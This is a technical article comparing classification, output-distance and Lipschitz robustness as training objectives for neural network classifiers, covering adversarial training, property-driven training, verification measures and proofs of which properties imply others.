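# Classification, output-distance and Lipschitz robustness as training objectives for neural networks

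## What does it mean to train a network for a robustness property?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a score for each class. Small changes to the input, often too small for a person to notice, can change which class scores highest. Robustness means resistance to such changes, and since the mid-2010s researchers have proposed many ways to train networks for it. The term covers several distinct properties. A network may keep its predicted class when the input shifts slightly, its output may move by no more than a fixed distance, or its output may move by no more than a fixed multiple of the shift. Whether training for one property also produces the others depends partly on their definitions and partly on how the training algorithm uses those definitions.

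### Classifiers, scores and loss

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is the usual test bed for this research. Each image has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so a classifier for MNIST is a function f from 784 numbers to 10. The ten outputs are raw scores, or logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. To get probabilities from the logits z₁, …, z₁₀, one applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

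pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training also needs a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The online textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, explains that cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood of the observed labels, so lowering it makes those labels more probable under the model. Gradient descent lowers the loss L by computing how it changes with each of the network's weights θ and moving the weights a small step, scaled by γ, in the direction that reduces it: θ ← θ − γ∇θL.

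Accuracy, by contrast, depends only on which logit is largest. The companion chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation*, warns that cross-entropy on held-out data can rise while accuracy is still improving, if the network becomes overconfident on a few mistakes. This can happen even when no input has been perturbed.

### How a small change alters a prediction

Here x̂ is an input from the dataset and x′ is an altered copy. A norm measures the size of the difference between them. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ε-ball around x̂ is the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x̂‖ ≤ ε. Under L∞ this ball is a cube, since every pixel can move by up to ε independently. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a corner of that cube lies at L2 distance √784 ε = 28ε from the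 centre. A value of ε therefore means little unless the norm is also given.

The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe a well-known case in which a network classifies a photograph of a pig as an airliner after noise imperceptible to humans is added. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that they arise because networks behave in a largely linear way, whereas an early guess had attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

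The argument starts from a single linear score, w·x̂, with one weight per pixel. Changing the input from x̂ to x′ adds w·(x′ − x̂) to the score. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε raises the score most by moving every pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose there are 784 weights, each of size 0.05, and ε is 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The score rises by 3.9, and a gap of 3.9 between two logits corresponds to odds of about 50 to 1. If the signs of the pixel changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.14.

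Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a one-step attack raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, which is deeper, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits after a change of this size, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink.

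None of this is necessarily a malfunction. Standard training minimises the average loss over the data, and Mądry and colleagues point out in their lecture notes that this objective includes no adversary. If we want robustness, we have to build it into the training procedure somewhere.

### Training on altered inputs

Data augmentation is the simplest way to train for robustness. It adds altered copies of the training images and keeps their labels, so a noisy 7 is still labelled 7. *Property-driven Training* (Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues, 2021) notes that even this requires choosing the size of ε, the norm, and the method of picking points inside the ball. How the points are picked matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on images with random noise of up to ε in each pixel. Its error rate under attack was 90.4%, no better than with no defence. Randomly adding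 or subtracting exactly ε at each pixel gave 86.2%. The linear calculation predicts this, because random noise hardly changes the score and so gives the network few difficult examples to learn from.

Adversarial training replaces the random copies with the worst ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, and kept recomputing the attacks against the current weights, the error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimum over weights of a maximum over inputs:

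minimise over θ the average, over data points (x̂, y), of max { L(f(x′), y) : x′ in the ε-ball around x̂ }

Here y is the correct label. Data augmentation with random noise has the same shape with an average in place of the inner maximum.

Training alternates between the two parts of the formula. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the x′ with the highest loss. The outer step holds that x′ fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. By Danskin's theorem, under suitable conditions, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the maximising x′, so the outer step does not need to differentiate through the search. Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, but the method works well in practice.

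For the inner search, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the full ε:

x′ = x̂ + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x̂), y))

For a linear model with two classes this is exactly the worst point in the cube. For a deep network it relies on the gradient at x̂ being a good guide to the whole cube, which it often isn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size s and recomputes the gradient each time:

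xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + s · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) )

The projection Π returns the point to the ball whenever a step has left it. For an L∞ ball that only means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. (The name is a little confusing, since the method climbs the loss. It descends on the loss with its sign reversed.)

The loss has many local maxima inside each ball, and PGD might stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher maxima could exist. Their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried, and their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46%. These figures measure accuracy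 only against the attacks tried. The loss that PGD reaches is a lower bound on the worst case, so a low value cannot rule out a worse input elsewhere in the ball.

### Adding a constraint to the loss

Both methods use the prediction loss throughout. A third approach writes down the wanted property and turns it into a loss of its own. *Property-driven training* is the usual name, and *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) describes it as training networks directly on a specification. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, give the general form of the specification:

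for all x′ in a region, the output f(x′) satisfies Q

The region need not surround a data point. One example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose networks score five possible instructions. The region in this example contains every situation in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower, and Q requires that "clear of conflict" never rank as the worst of the five. A robustness property is the special case in which the region is an ε-ball around x̂ and Q restricts the network's output for inputs in that ball.

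A differentiable logic, which is a set of rules for translating formulas into arithmetic, turns Q into a constraint loss L꜀ that measures how far the network is from satisfying it. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

α · L(f(x̂), y) + β · max { L꜀(x′) : x′ in the region }

The weights α and β set the balance between predicting well and satisfying Q. Casadio and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.2. Flinkow and colleagues let an algorithm adjust the balance during training, because the two losses can differ greatly in scale and a poor ratio lets one dominate the other.

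Training still consists of an inner search and an outer update, but both now use the constraint loss. PGD maximizes this loss, so it searches for the input that most violates Q, which may differ from the input with the highest cross-entropy. The outer update combines the gradient of the constraint loss at x′ with the gradient of the prediction loss at the unaltered x̂, whereas adversarial training computes its prediction loss at x′. Changing Q can therefore change both the inputs that the network trains on and the direction in which the weights move.

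This training depends on how the specification is translated into a loss. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* says that a low loss should guarantee that the network meets the specification, and that any network meeting the specification should have a low loss. Even if the translation satisfies both conditions, the result still depends on the inner search, because a low loss at the points PGD visits doesn't show that the loss is low in the rest of the region.

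### Samples, attacks and proofs

Casadio and colleagues distinguish three measures of how well a trained network satisfies a property. Constraint accuracy is the share of inputs, sampled at random from the balls around the data points, that satisfy the property. It estimates how often an ordinary user would run into a violation. Constraint security is the share of data points around which an attack, usually PGD, finds no violation. Constraint satisfaction is the share of data points around which the property holds for every input in the ball, which in practice means the share for which a verifier can prove it. Older papers use these terms less consistently. For example, the paper that introduced the differentiable logic DL2 used "constraint accuracy" for what is here called constraint security.

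A verifier such as Marabou takes the network, an input region and an output property, and uses linear programming and logical constraint solving to check the whole region. It either proves that no input in the region violates the property or produces one that does, unless it runs out of time.

The three measures can differ widely for the same network. In 2025 Flinkow and colleagues trained an MNIST network in the ordinary way and tested whether its output stayed within 0.05 of its original value when each pixel moved by up to 0.3. The network classified 99.3% of clean test images correctly, and 85.6% of random samples satisfied the property. Under attack the satisfaction rate was only 0.49%, so random sampling had greatly overstated the network's robustness.

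Attacks can also overstate a network's robustness. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) used DL2 to train MNIST networks to keep the correct class's logit above a fixed threshold for pixel changes of up to 0.1. PGD found no violation around any test image, a constraint security of 100%. On a random subset of the test images, Marabou proved the property for only 24.2% on average over five training runs and left 29.2% undecided after 30 seconds each. For the remaining 47% or so, a violation existed that PGD had missed. The figures varied considerably between runs, but far too little to explain the gap.

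### One word for several properties

The procedures above cover how to train for a property and check it afterwards, but not which property to choose. Casadio and colleagues, in work first released in 2021 and revised in 2022, noticed that the established methods are all described as training for "robustness" but optimise for different properties, so two networks with "robustness training" may have been trained for different things. Augmenting the data with relabelled copies trains the network to keep its predicted class when the input is changed. Adversarial training reduces a loss, which they interpreted as limiting how far the output can move. Lipschitz training limits the change in the output to a multiple of the change in the input. The DL2 constraint they examined requires the correct class to have a probability of at least 0.52.

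## What does each definition of robustness demand?

All four properties concern the same inputs, the ε-ball around a data point x̂, and differ only in what the network's output must do there. Write c for the class that the dataset gives to x̂, and f(x′)_c for the score that the network gives to class c at x′. For every x′ with ‖x′ − x̂‖ ≤ ε, the properties require:

- CR(ε), classification robustness: arg max f(x′) = c
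- SCR(ε, η), strong classification robustness: f(x′)_c > η
- SR(ε, δ), output-distance robustness: ‖f(x′) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ
- LR(ε, L), Lipschitz robustness: ‖f(x′) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x̂‖

### The parameters in words

The operator arg max returns the class with the highest score, so CR means that class c has the highest score everywhere in the ball. Equivalently, the margin (the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit) stays positive. The size of the margin doesn't matter, and CR has no parameter besides ε. Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for a language in which engineers write properties for verifiers to check, requires c to score strictly higher than every other class, so a tie counts as a failure. It also limits x′ to valid images, whose pixels are all between 0 and 1, so a pixel at 0 can't decrease.

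SCR requires one score to be at least η, without comparing it to the scores of other classes. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues trained networks with a constraint of this kind in *DL2* (2019). If the score is a probability and η is above 0.5, no other class can have a higher one, so SCR guarantees CR. Casadio and colleagues originally called SCR "approximate" classification robustness and later "strong" classification robustness, while Flinkow and colleagues (2026) use plain "classification robustness" for the requirement that predictions exceed a threshold.

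SR requires the output to stay within a distance δ of its value at x̂, regardless of class. LR replaces this fixed limit with L times the input's distance from x̂. With L = 10, the output may change by up to 1 at an input 0.1 away from x̂, but only by up to 0.1 at an input 0.01 away. SR with δ = 1 would allow a change of up to 1 at both inputs.

SR and LR don't need classes, so they also apply to networks that predict a quantity, for which CR and SCR would be meaningless. Flinkow and colleagues trained such a network to control a small gliding drone. Its single output is the position of the drone's centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. One of their four requirements was LR with L = 0.3 when the drone is close to its intended path.

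The value of L also depends on the norms. If every pixel of an MNIST image moves by 0.1, L = 10 allows the output to change by up to 1 when input distance is measured in L∞, but by up to 28 when it is measured in L2. Casadio and colleagues used L∞ distances, whereas the Lipschitz constraint of Flinkow and colleagues used L2 for both input and output, so a value of L from one paper can't be used directly in the other.

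### Four small networks

Suppose the input is a single number x, the data point is x̂ = 0 and ε = 0.1, so the ball is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. The first of two classes is correct, and the logits are (z, −z), where z depends on x. The network classifies x correctly when z is positive. Let δ = 1 and L = 10, and let the size of an output change be the larger of the two logit changes (the L∞ norm), which here is the size of the change in z. For SCR, the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e^(−2z)), and η = 0.52.

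- Network A: z = 1 + 8x.
- Network B: z = 1 at 0 and everywhere to the right. To the left it falls in a straight line to 0.5 at x = −0.01, and stays at 0.5 from there on.
- Network C: z = 0.1 + 2x.
- Network D: z = 1 + 50|x|.

| Network | Lowest z (CR: above 0) | Lowest probability of the correct class (SCR: above 0.52) | Largest change in z (SR: at most 1) | Largest change in z divided by change in x (LR: at most 10) |
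|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, holds | 0.60, holds | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, holds | 8, holds |
| B | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, holds | 0.73, holds | 0.5, holds | 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, fails |
| C | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, fails | 0.45, fails | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, holds | 2, holds |
| D | 1, holds | 0.88, holds | 50 × 0.1 = 5, fails | 50, fails |

Network B's output never changes by more than half of what SR permits, but the whole change happens almost at once. At x = −0.01 the output has already changed by 0.5, while LR allows only 0.1. The LR allowance reaches 0.5 at x = −0.05, and the network satisfies LR from there to the edge of the ball, so a check at the edge alone would miss the violation.

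Network C has the steadiest output of the four, but it is the only one that changes its prediction. It starts so close to the boundary between the classes that a drop of 0.1 produces a tie at x = −0.05, and it misclassifies anything further to the left. Network D, by contrast, has its lowest confidence in the correct class at the data point, and every perturbation raises it. This satisfies CR and SCR but violates SR as soon as x is more than 0.02 from 0.

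Network A satisfies every definition only because of the choice of norm. The L2 norm counts both logits, which makes every output change √2 times as large. A's largest change would then be 1.13 and its largest ratio 11.3, so it would fail both SR and LR.

LR as defined here compares each x′ only with x̂, not with other x′. Suppose network B's drop came further out, between x = −0.06 and x = −0.07. The slope there would still be 50, but LR allows a change of 0.7 at x = −0.07, so the network would pass. The usual mathematical Lipschitz bound covers every pair of points in the region and would exclude this network. Fischer and colleagues' Lipschitz constraint in DL2 is closer to the usual bound because it compares any point near one training image with any point near another.

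### A 7 that might be a 9

Casadio and colleagues illustrate the disagreement between SR and CR with two hypothetical MNIST images, this time with probabilities as outputs. One is a clear 7, and the network assigns that class a probability of 85%. If a small perturbation lowers this to 83%, the prediction stays the same and the output hardly changes, so both properties hold. If the perturbation lowers it to 45% and the prediction becomes 9, both fail (for any δ between 0.02 and 0.4, say).

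The other image is ambiguous, and the network gives it a 51% chance of being a 7. If a little noise raises this to 91%, the prediction is still 7, so CR holds, but the output has moved by 40 percentage points, so SR fails. If the noise instead lowers it to 49% and the prediction becomes 9, CR fails. SR still holds because the output has moved by only 2 points, the same as in the harmless change from 85% to 83%.

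Casadio and colleagues think SR gives the right result in both of these cases. If noise turns a near-even prediction into a near-certain one, they consider that a failure, even though CR permits it. They see no fault in a drop from 51% to 49% on an image that could be either digit, which violates CR. They add that CR and SCR make sense only where no genuine boundary between classes runs through the ball, and they recommend avoiding both properties where possible.

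*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) takes the opposite view. It argues that it is reasonable to expect the label to stay the same throughout the ball, but that expecting the whole distribution over classes to stay the same is "an overcorrection towards smoothness". The paper criticises the loss used in adversarial training, but its argument is also relevant to SR. If a slightly longer pen stroke really does make a 9 more likely, an accurate network should output different probabilities, which SR with a small δ does not allow. The paper proposes letting the output follow the true probabilities as the input changes.

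Which change is worse in the 7-or-9 example depends on how the output is used. If a machine sorts letters by the most probable digit, a change from 51% to 49% sends the letter to the wrong place, while a change from 51% to 91% has no effect. If the machine passes uncertain digits to a person, the change to 91% is more serious, because the digit no longer gets checked.

### The true label or the network's own output

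SR and LR, as defined above, compare the output at x′ with the network's own output at x̂. The 2021 version of Casadio and colleagues' paper instead compared the output at x′ with the true label y, and defined SR as ‖f(x′) − y‖ ≤ δ. For a classifier, y is usually a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest.

The two versions can give different results when a network's output is wrong but constant. If a network outputs the same probabilities at every point of the ball, with 10% on the correct class, it satisfies the own-output version for any δ. Its distance from the label is 0.9 throughout, so it fails the label version unless δ is at least 0.9.

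Casadio and colleagues changed the definition in 2022 because, if the constraint refers to the label, the constraint loss penalises a network for wrong predictions even where it is perfectly robust. The constraint loss then encourages accuracy, as the prediction loss already does, and its weight β no longer measures how much robustness counts.

The label version of LR has a more basic defect, because no network that ends in softmax can satisfy it with a label of ones and zeros, however large L is. It requires ‖f(x′) − y‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x̂‖. At x′ = x̂ the right-hand side is zero, so the output there must equal the label exactly, but softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly 1.

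CR and SCR use the true label. Casadio and colleagues explain that a version of SCR based on the network's own output would need arg max to find the class the network predicts at x̂, and SCR was designed to avoid arg max. They count this as another reason against both properties. The objection looks weak, since a program can compute the predicted class at x̂ beforehand and hold it fixed, so no gradient has to pass through arg max.

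This choice of reference point is older than the four definitions. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three meanings of "adversarial example" in common use:

- Prediction change: the class predicted at x′ differs from the class predicted at x̂.
- Corrupted instance: the class predicted at x′ differs from the true class of x̂.
- Error region: the class predicted at x′ differs from the true class of x′.

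CR rules out adversarial examples under the corrupted-instance definition. It treats x′ as a corrupted copy of x̂, so the network must give x′ the original label. If the perturbation turns an ambiguous 7 into a genuine 9, answering 9 is correct under the error-region definition but violates CR. The error-region definition is hard to use in practice because nobody has labels for the perturbed images. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) notes that the error-region and prediction-change definitions coincide if people see the same thing in x′ as in x̂ and the network classifies x̂ correctly. The corrupted-instance definition also agrees with them under those conditions.

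Later work defines SR by comparison with the network's own output. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) call this version "ε-δ-robustness" in *Logic of Differentiable Logics* and use it as their meaning of robustness throughout. Flinkow and colleagues (2025) and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) also use it. SR and CR scores for the same network therefore differ in both how a change is judged and what it is compared with. A network with 90% accuracy on clean images can satisfy SR around all of them but CR around at most 90%, because x̂ itself lies in the ball.

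### Logits or probabilities

CR is indifferent to whether the outputs are logits or probabilities, because softmax keeps the classes in the same order. For the other three properties the choice can reverse the verdict. Here are the four networks again, with the probability of the correct class alongside the logits:

| Network | Largest logit change | Probability at x̂ | Probability furthest from that value | Largest probability change |
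|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.881 | 0.599 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.10 |
| D | 5 | 0.881 | 0.99999 | 0.12 |

If the outputs are probabilities, every network passes with δ = 1, since no probability can change by more than 1. With δ = 0.2, network D passes, and network A, which passed every test on logits, is the only one that fails. D's logits change a lot, but they do so where the correct class already has most of the probability, so that probability has little room to rise.

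A bound on the logits also bounds the probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that if the logits move by no more than δ, the probabilities move by no more than δ/2. Likewise, a Lipschitz bound of L on the logits gives a bound of L/2 on the probabilities. This holds in every ℓp norm, including L2 and L∞, whereas earlier work had often assumed a factor of 1. Network A's logits move by 0.8, so its probabilities could move by at most 0.4, and they actually move by 0.28.

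*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the factor of 1/2 for the L2 norm from the derivative of softmax, which is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of probabilities. For a direction v of length 1 in the space of logits, vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v equals the variance of the entries of v when entry i has probability pᵢ. Two entries of v differ by at most √2, and the variance of a quantity with range r is at most r²/4, so this variance is at most 1/2. Softmax comes closest to this limit when two classes share the probability equally, so a given shift in the logits changes the probabilities most when the network is undecided.

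Limiting how much the probabilities change does not limit how much the logits change. Adding the same constant, such as 100, to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a network can satisfy SR on probabilities with δ = 0 while its logits change by any amount.

Published experiments differ on this choice, sometimes within one paper. Fischer and colleagues measured the L2 distance between logits for their Lipschitz constraint. One of their robustness constraints instead used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It had to stay below a limit whenever two training images were close. KL divergence uses ratios of probabilities, so it is sensitive to changes near 0 and 1 that barely affect a plain difference. From x̂ to the edge of the ball, it reaches 0.20 for network A and 1.07 for network D, so D is again less stable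 by this measure.

Casadio and colleagues reason about probabilities in the 7-or-9 example, but their experimental networks have no softmax layer because the verifier Marabou cannot handle one. The networks output raw scores, cut off at −100 and 100, and the setting δ = 10 makes sense only on that scale.

The SCR threshold of 0.52 has a similar history. Fischer and colleagues wrote their constraint as log p > δ, where p is the probability of the correct class, and listed δ as 0.52. No network can meet this constraint as written, because the logarithm of a probability is never above 0. Casadio and colleagues read 0.52 as a probability, which is surely what was meant, and its logarithm is about −0.65. Networks A, B and D satisfy SCR on that reading. If 0.52 is a threshold on the logit, only D does, because z falls to 0.2 in network A and to 0.5 in network B. With ten classes, a logit threshold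 doesn't guarantee the right prediction, because the correct class can score 0.6, which is above the threshold, while another class scores 3.

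## When does one kind of robustness guarantee another?

One property implies another if every network that satisfies the first around a data point also satisfies the second there. A single network that satisfies the first but not the second disproves the implication. Casadio and colleagues make three claims: LR implies SR, SCR implies CR, and no implication holds in either direction between LR or SR and SCR or CR. The first claim is true. The second holds for probabilities but not for logits. The third is too strong, because SR and LR both guarantee CR when the margin at x̂ is large enough, and SCR on probabilities always implies a weak form of SR.

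### Between Lipschitz and output-distance robustness

Suppose a network satisfies LR(ε, L). Every x′ in the ball is at most ε away from x̂, so

‖f(x′) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x̂‖ ≤ L · ε

and the network satisfies SR(ε, εL). This works in any norm, provided both properties use the same one.

LR is the stronger property only if δ is at least εL. Casadio and colleagues set ε = 0.1, L = 10 and δ = 10 in their experiments. At the edge of the ball, where LR allows the most change, it limits the output change to 1 and SR limits it to 10, so the LR target was ten times as strict even there. If δ had been 0.5, LR with L = 10 would not have implied SR.

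For the converse, take a network with a single input and x̂ = 0. Its output rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to δ at x = t, and is constant on either side. Two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0, can compute this:

f(x) = (δ/t) · (max(0, x) − max(0, x − t))

The ramp's output never changes by more than δ, so SR holds however small t is. At x = t, the output change divided by the input change is δ/t, so LR fails for every L below δ/t. SR therefore doesn't guarantee LR for any L calculated from ε and δ alone, because a narrow enough ramp has a slope greater than L. For example, with δ = 1, a ramp of width 0.0005 violates LR with L = 1,000.

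If a network satisfies SR, it can violate LR only at inputs closer than δ/L to x̂. When x′ is at least δ/L away, L times the distance is at least δ, so an output change of at most δ also satisfies LR.

The 2021 version of Casadio and colleagues' paper states the negative result correctly: there is no L for which SR(ε, δ) implies LR(ε, L). The 2022 version instead claims that some networks satisfy SR but fail LR for every L. This is false for ReLU networks, because each has a finite Lipschitz constant. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) give a short proof in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. Multiplying two vectors by a weight matrix scales the distance between them by at most the matrix's operator norm, which is finite, and ReLU never increases a distance. The product of the layers' operator norms is therefore a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.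 *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly bounds the constant in terms of the size and number of the weights and the number of layers.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except the attention layers used in transformers. No single L covers all inputs to an attention layer, but attention is smooth and so has a bounded slope on any closed ball, which means some L exists for each ε-ball. A function that satisfies SR but fails LR for every L has to be less regular than these networks. One example is √|x| around x̂ = 0, which changes by at most √ε within the ball, although the ratio √|x|/|x| grows without limit as x approaches 0.

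The 2022 wording would have been right for most networks under the 2021 definition, which compares the network's output with the label. Under that definition, only the right side of the inequality shrinks to zero as x′ moves towards x̂. If the output is compared with f(x̂) instead, both sides shrink together.

The ordinary Lipschitz condition, which covers every pair of points in the ball, implies LR, but LR does not imply the ordinary condition. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the counterexample of a function that returns x when x is rational and 0 otherwise. At x̂ = 0 it satisfies LR with L = 1 for any ε, because the output is never further from 0 than the input is. But the function is discontinuous within every interval, so it has no Lipschitz bound in any ball around 0. If LR(ε, L) holds at every point of a convex region, the ordinary bound follows, because we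 can divide the straight line between any two points into steps no longer than ε, apply LR to each step, and add up the changes.

### A threshold on one score

If the network's outputs are probabilities, SCR implies CR when η is at least 0.5, because the correct class then has more than half of the total. No lower threshold guarantees CR. For example, with η = 0.4, a network that gives the correct class 0.42 and another class 0.58 satisfies SCR but predicts the wrong class.

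Conversely, CR implies SCR(ε, 1/m), because the most probable of m classes has a probability above 1/m. With ten digit classes, η is only 0.1. With two classes, η is 0.5, so CR and SCR(ε, 0.5) are the same property.

On logits, SCR doesn't imply CR for any threshold η, because logits have no fixed total and the correct class can score η + 1 while another scores η + 2. CR doesn't imply SCR on logits either. If the correct class has a logit of −1 and all others have −5, the prediction is right but SCR with η = 0 fails. Adding 10 to every bias in the last layer would change these logits to 9 and 5, which satisfies SCR, without changing any prediction or probability.

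When SCR is defined on logits, neither SCR nor CR implies the other. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) define SCR this way and call CR the stronger notion, reversing the order given by Casadio and colleagues. They are right that a bound on one logit does not prevent label changes. But CR is not stronger, because it does not imply SCR, as the logits of −1 and −5 show.

Fischer and colleagues put the threshold on a log-probability in their experiments, but on the logit when they explain their training procedure. Only the log-probability version can guarantee the right prediction, and only if the threshold is at least log 0.5, or about −0.69.

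### How a margin connects the two groups

Casadio and colleagues use the 7-or-9 example to argue that SR and LR are unrelated to CR and SCR. Networks C and D also show this on logits. C satisfies SR and LR but changes its prediction, while D violates both but keeps its prediction.

Making δ or L smaller still does not guarantee CR. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* observes that CR rarely holds at every input. It would require any two regions with different classes to be separated by a strip of width ε throughout which the two classes tie. An ordinary network has a sharp boundary, and points close to it violate CR however slowly the output changes.

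The missing information is how far x̂ is from that boundary in terms of scores, which is what the margin measures. Suppose SR(ε, δ) holds on logits, with output changes measured in L∞. The correct class's logit can fall by at most δ and any other logit can rise by at most δ. For every other class i,

f(x′)_c − f(x′)_i ≥ f(x̂)_c − f(x̂)_i − 2δ

If the margin at x̂ is above 2δ, the right side is positive for every i, so CR(ε) holds. Under LR, the output changes by at most Lε, so a margin above 2Lε guarantees CR(ε).

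With L2 output distance, the factor falls from 2 to √2. If the correct logit changes by a and another by b, SR requires a² + b² ≤ δ². The gap between the two logits shrinks by b − a, which is at most √2δ, reached when a = −δ/√2 and b = δ/√2. SR therefore guarantees CR when the margin exceeds √2δ, and LR guarantees CR when the margin exceeds √2Lε.

Neither factor can be smaller without more information about the network. If the margin is exactly 2δ, the correct logit can fall by δ while another rises by δ under SR in L∞, which produces a tie. If the margin is smaller, the prediction can be wrong. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, network D has a margin of 2 and its logits change by 5, but every change favours the correct class.

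Casadio and colleagues wrote that the two groups of definitions agree on images that the network classifies with high confidence and disagree on the rest. The margin condition specifies how high the confidence must be for SR to imply CR. CR never implies SR on logits, whatever the margin, because the correct class's logit can increase by any amount without changing the prediction.

The proof uses nothing specific to logits, so it also covers probabilities. If a network gives an image an 85% chance of being a 7 and 15% of being a 9, the margin is 0.7, and SR with any δ below 0.35 protects the prediction. At 51% and 49%, δ would have to be below 0.01.

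By the same reasoning, SR implies SCR if the correct class's score at x̂ is above η + δ. Under SR, no score moves by more than δ within the ball, so the correct class's score stays above η.

For a network with a softmax layer, it is better to apply the margin condition before softmax than after it. Suppose there are two classes and the logits move by at most 0.8. On logits, CR needs a margin above 1.6, which corresponds to a probability above 0.83 for the correct class. Softmax at least halves the change, so the probabilities move by at most 0.4. On probabilities, the margin must therefore exceed 0.8, which means the correct class needs a probability above 0.9. Network A, at 0.88, passes the first test but fails the second. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* proves that no factor below 1/2 works in general, contrary to an earlier paper's value of 1/4. But when a network is confident, its probabilities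 move by less than half the change in the logits.

### From a probability threshold to a bounded output

SCR applied to probabilities implies SR without any condition on the margin. The data point x̂ lies in its own ball, so under SCR(ε, η) the correct class has a probability between η and 1 at both x̂ and x′, and the two values differ by less than 1 − η. Every other class has a probability between 0 and 1 − η at both points, so its probability also changes by less than 1 − η. The network therefore satisfies SR(ε, 1 − η) in L∞.

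For L2, any list of class probabilities with at least η on the correct class equals η on that class plus (1 − η) times another list of probabilities, q. The difference between two such lists is (1 − η) times the difference between their q's. The L2 distance between the q's is at most √2, so δ = √2(1 − η).

Casadio and colleagues' claim that the groups are unrelated is therefore false if the last layer is softmax, as they assume. But the resulting bound is weak. With their η of 0.52, δ is 0.48 in L∞, so a jump in confidence from 53% to 93%, the kind of change they consider a failure, satisfies both SCR and this version of SR. To get δ down to 0.05, η would have to be 0.95, and the network would have to be at least 95% sure everywhere in the ball. CR alone gives an even weaker bound. With m classes, it implies SR(ε, 1 − 1/m) on probabilities, so δ is 0.9 for ten digits.

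None of this extends to LR. A network could satisfy SCR with η = 0.52 even if the correct class's probability jumped from 0.6 to 0.9 over an arbitrarily short distance.

### The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

The condition for LR can also be solved for the radius. If the margin at x̂ is above 2Lr, the prediction cannot change within distance r, so every r below

margin / (2L)

is safe, as long as LR holds out to that distance. With L2 distances the limit is margin / (√2L). For network A, where the margin is 2 and L is 8, it is 0.125, and z = 1 + 8x does reach zero at x = −0.125. A guaranteed radius of this kind is called a certificate.

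Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a sharper version. They follow the gap between the top class c and another class j along the straight line from x̂ to x′. For j to catch up, the gap has to close completely along that line. It closes no faster than the gradients of the two logits allow, which gives a safe radius of

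(f(x̂)_c − f(x̂)_j) / max ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖

where y ranges over a ball of radius R around x̂. The result is the smallest such value over all j, or R if that is smaller, and one can choose R to make it as large as possible. The gradient norm has to match the input norm: L∞ inputs need the L1 norm of the gradient difference, and L2 inputs need its L2 norm.

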